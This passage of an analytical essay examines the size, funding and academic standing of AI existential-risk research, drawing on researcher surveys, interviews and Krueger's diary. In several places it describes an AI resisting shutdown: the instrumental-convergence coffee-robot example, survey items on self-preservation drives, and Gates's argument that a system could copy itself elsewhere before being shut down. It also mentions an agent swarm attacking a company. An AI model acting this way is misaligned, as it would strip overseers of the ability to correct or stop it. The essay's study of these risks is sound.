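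| People working on climate change | gap | gap | tens of billions of dollars a year (a forum commenter's guess, 2023) |
| People working on other existential risks | gap | gap | about $1 billion a year against the worst pandemics (a forum commenter citing 80,000 Hours, 2023) |
| AI ethics researchers | gap | gap | 6.0% of papers at ten conferences in 2025, against 6.4% for AI safety (Silva) |
| Effective altruists | gap | gap | |

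The field is tiny compared with the number of AI researchers. Its true share is probably below 1%, because Leech's figure leaves out industry and AI research has grown since 2020. This comparison is the relevant one for judging whether enough of the people who understand AI are working to prevent a catastrophe. The company figure looks less extreme partly because it covers only four employers.

Work on climate change is far larger, judging by its funding. If it received $50 billion a year, a figure within the commenter's range, the $2 billion to $3 billion that AI safety probably receives in 2026 would be 4% to 6% as much. But a broad count of climate workers would include people who install solar panels. The closest equivalent in AI might be the professor who makes image classifiers more robust, and McAleese didn't count him. It would be fairer to compare existential risk researchers with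 people who study climate catastrophe and campaign to prevent it, which would make the gap smaller.

AI may already be crowded compared with other existential risks. When the commenter gave the figure of $1 billion for pandemics, others in the same discussion estimated that AI safety had received about $300 million in 2022. AI safety funding has since grown several times over, while the pandemic figure was already old and discounted spending that helped less. Someone who wants humanity to prepare for many kinds of disaster could reasonably find the AI group large, even though it is a tiny part of computer science.

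Silva counts slightly more AI safety papers than AI ethics papers, but most of the safety papers are not obviously about catastrophe, so the existential risk group probably publishes much less than the ethics group. A headcount can't show whether the existential risk group takes attention away from the ethics group.

The missing figure for effective altruists is the most unfortunate, because complaints that AI takes up everything are most common in their movement. If there were 10,000 committed effective altruists and half of the 1,100 were among them, AI researchers would make up 5.5% of the movement. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 worked full-time on its causes, the same 550 people would be more than a quarter of that workforce. They could easily be a majority of those who concentrate on the long-term future. A newcomer who discovers the field through effective altruism will therefore meet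 many of these researchers, while one who discovers it in a computer science department may not meet any.

### When would AI safety stop being neglected?

In 2023 someone on an online forum for effective altruists noticed that well-informed people had begun to say AI safety was no longer neglected, or soon wouldn't be. Others disagreed, and nobody had said what would count as neglected, so the forum user asked for a standard.

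The most ambitious standard for calling AI safety "non-neglected" took the American military and the campaign against climate change as models. Under it, governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety. Tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and legislation, and many more on particular technologies. Plenty of them would not think of their jobs as altruistic. There would be backup plans, comparable to geoengineering for the climate, and the effort would at least plausibly be on course to succeed. The person who proposed this standard thought that friends who called AI safety "non-neglected" might mean only that it was no longer automatically the best choice for everyone regardless of their talents.

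AI safety is still severely neglected compared with climate, with around 1% of the money. But climate and military budgets are poor guides to what it takes to keep AI under control. Climate policy is expensive mainly because it involves replacing power stations, vehicles and heating systems, and countries spend heavily on their armed forces because their rivals do. Keeping AI under control could take a few thousand good researchers and a treaty, or far more than anyone now spends on the climate.

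Another participant offered 15,000 full-time scientists as an example of a clear threshold, without endorsing it. If the field kept growing by 40% a year from 1,100 people, it would reach that size in 2033. Someone else wanted to see whether media attention led to more than a few hundred people working on the problem itself, and whether governments gave it priority over competing goals. He pointed out that even after Covid-19, Congress had not approved a bill to prevent pandemics. One commenter preferred to wait for promising technical solutions or, failing that, for agreements that could stop anyone from building dangerous systems. The reply was that these would show the problem was closer to being solved, whereas "neglected" should describe the resources going into the problem.

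In another discussion among effective altruists, a commenter argued that AI safety could receive far more resources than other causes without receiving too much. If it is ten times as large a problem as pandemics, and returns are logarithmic, it should get ten times the resources. Crowding within the movement therefore can't show whether AI safety is neglected without an estimate of how much attention the problem deserves.

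One participant in the 2023 debate calculated when an extra dollar would do as much good in AI safety as in pandemic work, using the figure of $1 billion a year for pandemics. For someone who thinks AI risk is ten times as important and tractable, this happens once AI safety receives $10 billion a year, and for someone who thinks it is a hundred times as important and tractable, $100 billion. He warned that pandemic funding would probably change, which would move these thresholds.

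The same calculation can be done backwards from current spending. If AI safety receives $2 billion to $3 billion in 2026 and pandemics still receive $1 billion, an extra dollar does more good against pandemics unless AI risk is at least two or three times as important and tractable. Most people who work on AI risk would say it easily passes that test, though Hanson, with his median of 2150, would presumably say it fails.

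## What other AI researchers think of the field

Surveys of other AI researchers come closest to measuring what they think of the field, but most of the questions are about the danger, not the people who study it. A researcher could accept that AI might cause human extinction and still think that existential risk researchers do poor work.

### Field's 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they believed about catastrophic risk and how much they knew about the research on it. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most people on his list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship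 that funded the survey. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One from AI safety was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any final goal tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. This idea is a step in 80,000 Hours' argument for the risk.

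Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. His results show that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves 16% who knew a little. The alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems the goals people intend, was much better known, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well.

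These gaps are not strong evidence of low regard for the field. About four in ten respondents were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields, which are ordinary machine learning concepts. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis.

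That statement was one of nine that Field asked people to rate. He based them on objections from 42 interviews that Gates (2022) held with AI researchers about the arguments for existential risk. The table shows seven of the nine, slightly shortened.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
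| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who think future systems will have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expect AI systems to try to preserve themselves also tend to worry about catastrophe. These are clusters of beliefs rather than of people, and many respondents would not fit neatly into either. Since 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about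 catastrophic risks and 43% said that the risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

Only the last statement in the table is about the value of the work. Few people agreed with it, and respondents from industry rejected it at least as firmly as the safety researchers did. So there is little sign that AI experts resent safety research. But the statement combines two accusations, and someone could reject it because they think safety work is too marginal to slow anything down. "Safety work" also covers much more than existential risk.

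### Does ignorance explain the lack of concern?

Field found that the experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, safety researchers could gain respect by explaining their work better.

Field's figures show a weak relationship between familiarity with safety ideas and views on AI risk, although he calls it strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Its correlation with the belief that we can always turn AI systems off was somewhat stronger, at −0.30. Familiarity with any of the safety ideas had almost no correlation with the view that technical researchers should be concerned.

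A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of the −0.23. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements, out of about 84 people. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale and the academics averaged 3.27, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. Suppose the seven also knew instrumental convergence better than everyone else by two standard deviations. Even if knowledge and concern were completely unrelated among the other 77 people, the correlation for the whole sample would be about

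−(1/12 × 11/12 × 1.4 × 2) ≈ −0.21.

Safety researchers know the field's vocabulary because they work in it, and many of them presumably joined because they were already worried.

Concern could lead to knowledge among the others too. Someone who starts to worry about AI will read about it and pick up the terms, while an engineer who finds the subject silly has no reason to learn them. A taste for abstract argument might also produce both concern and knowledge. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems and tolerates thought experiments.

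Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one on alignment by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but he could not show that the readings had made a difference. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The result is only weak evidence that ignorance is not the main obstacle. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people, divided among four groups, continued past them, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Knowledge and concern may well reinforce each other, but Field's data give little reason to expect that teaching colleagues the vocabulary would persuade them.

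### What worries researchers most

University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries and asked, without listing possible answers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 replies by topic and existential risk came sixteenth.

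| Concern | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam concludes that the researchers' worries are more immediate and more varied than headlines about extinction suggest. Her figures support this, although the 3.4% depends partly on how the team divided up the topics. One reply in the disempowerment category predicted that humans would lose power as AI systems became more capable and independent, which is an existential risk if the loss is permanent. Some people who wrote about control may have meant the same thing. The last four rows add up to 10.4%, so even if every reply in them counts, about nine in ten researchers wrote about something else. The true share of people with some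 such worry is probably lower than 10.4%, because the full list adds up to about 137%, which means some replies must appear under more than one topic.

A few replies hint at how other researchers see the field. One researcher who feared malicious use specified that they weren't worried about a rogue superintelligence like the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another, whose concern the team classified as hype, complained about people who treat AI as evil, as though we lived in a science-fiction film. Hype was a more common concern than existential risk, but the category also includes exaggerated promises about what AI can do, so it doesn't show how many people think the warnings are overblown.

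### Asked for a probability

AI Impacts, the organisation that interviewed Hanson, asks about extinction directly. It has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 results, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the newest round. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that researchers answered that round in December 2024 but AI Impacts did not publish the study until September 2026.

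The main question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full, asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
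| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled in a year, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people in the middle change their answers. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, just enough to put the median there. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported that the 2023 share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. The response rate also fell between the two rounds, so a different mix of people may explain part of the change.

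AI Impacts also asked about safety research, and 72% of the 2024 respondents wanted more or much more of it, the most favorable result for the field in any of these surveys. But the question again covered AI safety of every kind, and people might want more research because they admire the existing work or because they think it has achieved too little. Agreement that the danger is real also did not extend to what should be done about it. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed more slowly.

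The answers are also almost two years old. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is too small and the question too different to show whether researchers have become more worried since 2024.

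### Who answers, and who refuses

If worried researchers are more likely to take part, the AI Impacts figures are too high. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, considered the case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. About 40% of respondents in 2023 gave extinction a probability of at least 10%, but in that case only about 20% of all researchers would hold that view. The same correction would reduce the 2024 figure from 51% to about 26%.

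AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by the project's leader, Katja Grace, gives reasons to think the bias is smaller. The invitation to the 2023 survey mentioned only the future of AI progress, AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Grace also looked separately at people who had given those effects little or no thought, and their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

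Grace's comparison is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. It also counts against Field's idea that ignorance keeps people calm, since the researchers who had thought least about the subject gave the same median. But it also shows that many respondents may hold their opinions lightly. Someone who answers "5%" but can't remember ever thinking about the question has not reached a considered judgement about extinction, and may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

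Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and wanted funders to pay for research that would do so.

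Other researchers had related complaints about the AI Impacts survey. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation, and suspected that the survey mostly attracted junior people with fewer emails to answer. Some critics also distrusted AI Impacts because effective altruists had funded it.

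Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In the later *FAQ* she added that people had often claimed nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this. She also explained that half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

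Grace's reply works if the aim is to show that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger. Dietterich's objection to assuming very capable machines also doesn't apply to the main question, which is about "future AI advances" and doesn't specify how capable AI will become. But he is right that the answers are a poor estimate of the danger, and Grace herself treats them as rough. His refusal also shows that the results can leave out critics. A small informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts thinks the true figure is lower.

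### Why 3% and 10% can both be right

The 3% is a share of researchers, while the 10% is a probability that the median researcher gives. If 100 researchers all thought that AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction and was certain to flood the internet with misinformation, they might all name misinformation as their biggest worry. The share naming existential risk would then be 0%, even though their median probability of extinction would be 10%.

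Real researchers seem to resemble these imaginary ones. In 2024 AI Impacts also asked how concerning various developments would be over the next thirty years. The spread of false information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of respondents, and powerful AI with badly set goals was for 46%. Misinformation therefore ranked well ahead of rogue AI on both the open and the closed questions, but on a closed question respondents can also report their lower-ranked worries.

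Closed questions can also create concern, or at least make it look more definite. A researcher who never thinks about extinction won't mention it when asked an open question, but will usually give a number when asked for one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and judged that 18 of them had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is much milder than extinction. But when experts rate three-quarters of a list as potentially catastrophic, a high rating for any one item doesn't show that they think about it much at other times.

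The results also depend on who is asked and about what. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group was small and selected, and the interviews were about that subject. But the larger AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less, so the surveys could be missing some of the most worried people.

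The open question shows that other AI researchers pay very little attention to existential risk, and it is a better guide to this than the closed questions. The closed questions are more informative about how researchers respond when someone raises the subject, and they suggest that most will not dismiss it outright. Both results are consistent with Krueger's memory of colleagues who listened politely and then talked about something else.

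### How the arguments were received in 2022

Interviews can show how researchers react to the arguments, which short survey answers can't. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Gates interviewed 86 researchers who had papers accepted at two leading conferences. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI. Most participants were men, and many were senior doctoral students in the United States or Europe.

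In an earlier survey, about 76% of respondents had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's later survey, 70% of academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Both samples are small, but the change is large enough to suggest that the field's central idea became much better known.

Gates first gave the researchers the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Many agreed, partly because they saw similar failures in the systems they worked with. Others expected ordinary progress to solve the problem, thought perfect alignment was unnecessary, or pointed out that humans also disagree about values.

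Fewer accepted the argument from instrumental convergence, that such a system would resist shutdown. Some said that AI systems don't work that way, or that future designers would avoid building ones that do. Others thought that people could physically stop a dangerous system, or not tell it that it could be shut down. Gates answered that a system clever enough to act in the world would probably find out, and might copy itself elsewhere before anyone could shut it down. As Gates acknowledged, no real system had done anything like this by 2022, so the researchers had only the argument to judge.

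Several researchers, like Hanson, preferred to wait until it was clearer what kind of AI people would build. Others thought misuse or nuclear war was more pressing (Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way). Gates had some sympathy with waiting, but thought human-level AI might arrive too soon for it. Many researchers were also tired of public comparisons with the *Terminator* films, and could easily direct that frustration at anyone who talks about dangerous AI.

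These reactions are mostly objections to the argument, and many are reasonable. The researchers were willing to discuss the subject seriously for up to an hour with a stranger who believed in the danger. But people who agree to such an interview may be unusually patient, and because Gates often argued back, some may have been more agreeable than they felt. Gates also presented the results before finishing the analysis, and did not say what percentage of people accepted each argument.

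### The question nobody has asked

Gates's conversations were about arguments, and the surveys covered probabilities, worries and how much safety research people want. A survey of standing would need questions about the researchers, such as whether machine-learning professors would encourage a good student to join the field, whether they would hire someone whose best work was on the shutdown problem, and whether they think the field's papers are better or worse than those in their own speciality. Asking the same questions about AI ethics or robotics would show whether a low rating reflected contempt for existential risk researchers or academics' ordinary preference for their own subject.

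None of the studies described here measured how competent other AI researchers think existential risk researchers are, or how valuable they think the work is. No other survey seems to have measured this either, and citation rates can't replace such a survey.

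## How the researchers describe their own standing

Without such a survey, most of the evidence about the researchers' standing comes from the researchers themselves. They make five kinds of complaint: colleagues mock them, colleagues listen politely and carry on as before, people agree with them but do nothing, employers overrule them, and others in their own field ignore them. Some of this treatment doesn't imply low standing. A company that overrules a safety researcher, for example, has still judged her worth hiring.

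David Krueger gives the fullest account in *Diary of a Doomer*, a series of blog posts from 2026 about more than twelve years of arguing with other AI researchers. He was a student in one of the leading deep-learning groups when hardly anyone there had considered the danger. He believes he was the second person to enter AI largely out of fear of human extinction. He had thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had once supervised him as an intern, had started a couple of years earlier.

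### Mockery

When Krueger arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry about extinction, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might never have thought about it. Most had never thought about it, though he met a few who welcomed replacement.

In the first conversation Krueger remembers, over drinks, someone from his laboratory asked what would happen after people built superhuman AI. Krueger said it would "eat the earth", after which things were hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as though he were crazy. He tried to explain that it would probably want to colonise the universe, and could turn the planet and its inhabitants into something more useful to it. People new to the subject would probably have reacted this way whatever they thought of research on AI risk, which hardly existed at the time.

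A longer argument began after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, went on Radio Canada to play down the danger. He posted the broadcast to the group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio thought that worried people read too much science fiction. Krueger vividly remembers him arguing around that time that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

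Krueger recalls mockery from virtually everyone he talked to in this period. But the subject still got a lot of attention. One of the most important people in the discipline answered a master's student eleven times, and other people wrote the remaining 34 messages. Krueger thinks they engaged only because the book's publicity had forced AI researchers to defend themselves.

His first email to the list, which he reprints, is more cheerful than the diary. He told his colleagues that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He was trying to win over sceptics, so he had a reason to make the subject sound respectable. But he wrote the email at the time and the diary about eleven years later.

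Some of the mockery is public. Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The joke implies that the problem is so far off that work on it now would be wasted. Robin Hanson made much the same case for waiting, and a person could accept it without thinking badly of anyone who disagreed. The joke would still have been unpleasant for a student who had just told his supervisor that he wanted to work on the problem.

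Mockery continued after leading AI researchers began to agree with Krueger. The *r/SneerClub archives* include a thread about a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many leading AI researchers. A participant contrasted real dangers, such as automated weapons and the arrest of dissidents, with a "magical superintelligence" that deletes all life on earth. A moderator locked the thread when it turned into a debate, explaining that the forum existed for sneering. The participants were anonymous, so the thread is evidence of ridicule on the internet but weak evidence of ridicule in university departments.

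According to *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), an essay by someone on the safety side, numerous AI safety advocates were also "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun between about 2015 and 2020, both online and in private. LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, was the best-known sceptic among the founders of deep learning. The essay's writer had often found his views thoughtful and reasonable. The account is fairly credible because people rarely invent bad behaviour by their own side. It suggests that some of the hostility Krueger met may have been a reaction to other advocates' rudeness.

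### Polite indifference

By about 2016 the mockery had mostly stopped, and people instead politely called Krueger's work "cool" and changed the subject. That year researchers held the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference. In conversations he calls surreal, Krueger would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would reply by describing their own work on, say, computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they said they didn't know or weren't really worried.

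The comments Krueger heard about his work sound like ordinary conference small talk. People would have told a specialist in graph neural networks that her work was cool too, and Krueger says they treated his topic with much the same respect as any other. This bothered him because his topic, if he was right, concerned the survival of everyone in the room. His complaint is that people gave the danger too little weight, which is weak evidence that they had a low opinion of him.

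By then, Bengio had come to think the concern was valid and that a few people should work on it, but he thought other problems were more pressing. He now campaigns for action against the risk.

### Why did they dismiss it?

In his 2023 essay for *New Scientist*, Krueger concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in copying human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders revived the old question, researchers assumed that the outsiders were ignorant, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments. Another obstacle was that no safe experiment could show whether an AI system would kill everyone.

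This history is plausible, but it doesn't show that the researchers were wrong. Someone who has watched several predictions of human-level AI fail may reasonably want strong evidence before believing the next one. Field's survey also gave little support to the idea that ignorance explains the lack of concern.

The treatment of Stuart Russell is better evidence for Krueger's view. Sceptics could dismiss Bostrom because he was a philosopher, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned about AI in 2014, because he did not work on it. But Russell had co-written the main AI textbook. Krueger thinks Russell's warnings should have ended the claim that no serious expert was worried, but other people in deep learning dismissed him as old-fashioned. Each objection has some merit. Together they meant that only deep-learning researchers could give warnings that would be taken seriously, and hardly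 any of them had thought about the question.

They also had reasons not to start. Deep learning had itself been a fringe subject until about 2012. In 2009 Krueger heard a professor praise neural networks and then add the conventional view that they didn't work. He suspects that the founders of deep learning, having finally won that argument, did not want to hear that their success might be a disaster.

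Krueger says a different accusation is now common, that talk of extinction is a corporate scam to make AI look powerful. He replies that the field is older than the companies. He is right about the dates, since Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about a decade before DeepMind existed. But a company can exploit a worry it did not invent. Transformer describes AI companies warning of catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the people who can prevent it.

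### Agreement without action

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this from the perspective of someone who failed to act. In 2022 its author read Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone and found it intellectually convincing, but "didn't do that much about it". They later became involved in AI safety and came to prefer more moderate worries, such as mass unemployment. Deep down, they doubted that AI could cause extinction or a serious loss of control within a few years. They changed their mind after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

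One confession is weak evidence about other people, though it is less self-serving than most complaints of neglect. It also suggests that when Krueger's colleagues granted that he had a point, they may have meant that they could find no mistake in his argument but did not believe its conclusion in the way they believed everyday facts.

In his *New Scientist* essay, Krueger suggests another explanation, that convincing people of the danger is not enough to change what they do. Many people, he says, might choose to deploy an AI system that had a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. Someone who took that bet would keep the gains while exposing everyone else to the risk. He had already made the point in his email to the Montreal mailing list, where he ranked political change above research because many companies and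 governments would find the immediate rewards of powerful AI more attractive than safety.

People may also stay out of the field because they lack the opportunity to join it. Its training fellowships have few places, and a rejected applicant who goes back to an ordinary job may believe in the danger as firmly as the people who turned him down.

### Employers who overrule

Evidence about employers is harder to get, because people who work for AI companies risk their careers by talking. In late 2025 a former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer for fear of retaliation, described the company's publication review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. People who expected a refusal lost interest in starting the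 work, so the review may have prevented research that was never formally rejected. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI was going to be than about its downsides.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, says he was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure at OpenAI, although he thinks that would be harder now. The two accounts could both be true if the rules changed, and Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish around 2022. Neither man gave an example of a finding that the company suppressed. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the research done outside the companies, so Transformer has some incentive to publish a story that makes independent research look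 better.

Most large companies check what their scientists publish, but the complaint is more serious in AI risk research than it would be in battery research, because outsiders may need the results to judge whether the company's product is dangerous to them. Researchers in this position may have high salaries, plenty of computing power and their managers' respect, but they have no say in how the company uses their work, and some have resigned over that.

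### Complaints from inside the field

funnyfranco (2025), in *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, accuses the AI safety community of refusing to discuss the possibility that extinction is already inevitable. Members may say that the problem is hard or that time is short, but anyone who says that it is too late becomes a "crank" or a "defeatist". He blames incentives. Conferences accept papers that propose a technique and funders pay for projects that might work, so a researcher who has privately given up has to pretend otherwise.

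He is probably right about papers, since a researcher who fears extinction has good reason to write an abstract about interpretability and leave the fear out. This is part of why counts of existential risk papers vary so much. But he admits that he is not part of the community and that nobody stops people from publishing such views. His essay stayed on the forum with a score of –5, so readers saw it and disliked it. The idea can't be entirely unsayable either, since Yudkowsky's 2022 list came close to it and was widely read.

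He also compares himself to the people who believed in neural networks when most AI researchers considered them a dead end. People remember the rejected ideas that turned out to be right, but nobody keeps a list of the ones that were wrong, so examples like this don't show how likely a rejected idea is to be right.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found the field more divided than outsiders may suppose. The interviewer asked the experts to ignore other people's opinions and to name big mistakes the community had made. Established experts can volunteer answers to such a question more easily than newcomers can, so the interviews don't show that the field listens to everybody.

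Members of the field also complain about one another. In a 2023 forum post quoted by Transformer, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. He warned that academics who looked at the field's online forums saw people who were very confident but knew little. Hanson, who is further outside the field, has complained that its leaders stopped answering its long-standing critics. If academics think poorly of research they never see in their own journals, the researchers who chose not to submit it are partly responsible.

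### The same complaints in 2010

Such complaints predate Krueger's career. *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (Roko, 2010) appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. It argued that work on existential risk makes a person unpopular for reasons economists would recognise. A small group with a lot to lose usually defeats a large group in which each person has little to gain. Someone who spends her evenings on the work takes time and money away from her partner, friends and children, who notice and punish her for it, while several billion strangers each gain a tiny amount of safety and never think about her.

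Roko said his family and friends had put pressure on him, and that a vitally important person in the movement had a partner who wanted them to do less. He refused to give details. He also wrote that believing in a grave danger that only a select group understood "makes you feel like you are in a cult".

A reader called this "victim-thinking" and told him to find friends who approved. The reader added that families resent any activity that takes up somebody's time, which seems correct. A partner who complains about weekends spent on AI risk might complain as much about weekends spent on golf. Another reader recommended joining a respectable university department, arguing that nobody thought the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was dangerously weird.

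The most useful reply came from a sympathiser, who explained why a university might not help. He said philosophers accepted Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what we can infer from our existence as observers, but his work on superintelligence was a poor choice for an ordinary career in philosophy. Economists did not see Hanson's papers on machine intelligence as work that would advance a career. In the small field of machine ethics, military drones were a better topic than extinction. Bostrom's institute at Oxford could study what it liked largely because donors paid for it. The sympathiser cited no survey of philosophers, but if he was right, the same people had one reputation for their work on AI risk and another for everything else, so the problem was the topic and not their ability. Another participant noticed that established scientists studied nuclear war and asteroid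 impacts without embarrassment, and suspected that the pressure applied mainly to AI.

Some readers on the same page thought the field had not yet earned much respect. One compared the Singularity Institute, the former name of Yudkowsky's organisation, to an imaginary Relativity Foundation, which Einstein left the patent office to set up and which spent ten years promoting a forthcoming theory without publishing any rigorous results. When the reader asked to see the work of four people connected with the institute, he learned that the research of one of them was secret. This secrecy must have lost the institute some of the respect it wanted, since physicists could not have admired Einstein's theory if he had never shown it to them. Yudkowsky felt "viscerally insulted" when the same reader suggested that he could do his research in his spare time, and the reader apologised.

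People in the field also expected prejudice they had not yet experienced. *Best career models for doing research?*, another early LessWrong discussion, lists the disadvantages of working outside a university and says that journals "might be biased" against freelance researchers. This guess about editors could have discouraged freelancers from submitting papers.

### Bostrom's dung flies

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that there was more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks. In 2013 he repeated the point by comparing the number of academic papers on existential risks with the number on dung beetles. He admitted in the earlier paper that researchers always conclude that their own subject needs more research, but he said that in this case it was true.

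The comparison is memorable but not very fair. Dung flies are easy to watch and breed, and biologists have learned a lot from them about how males compete to father offspring. A search for "existential risk" or "human extinction" also misses most writing about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, because the writers had no reason to use either phrase.

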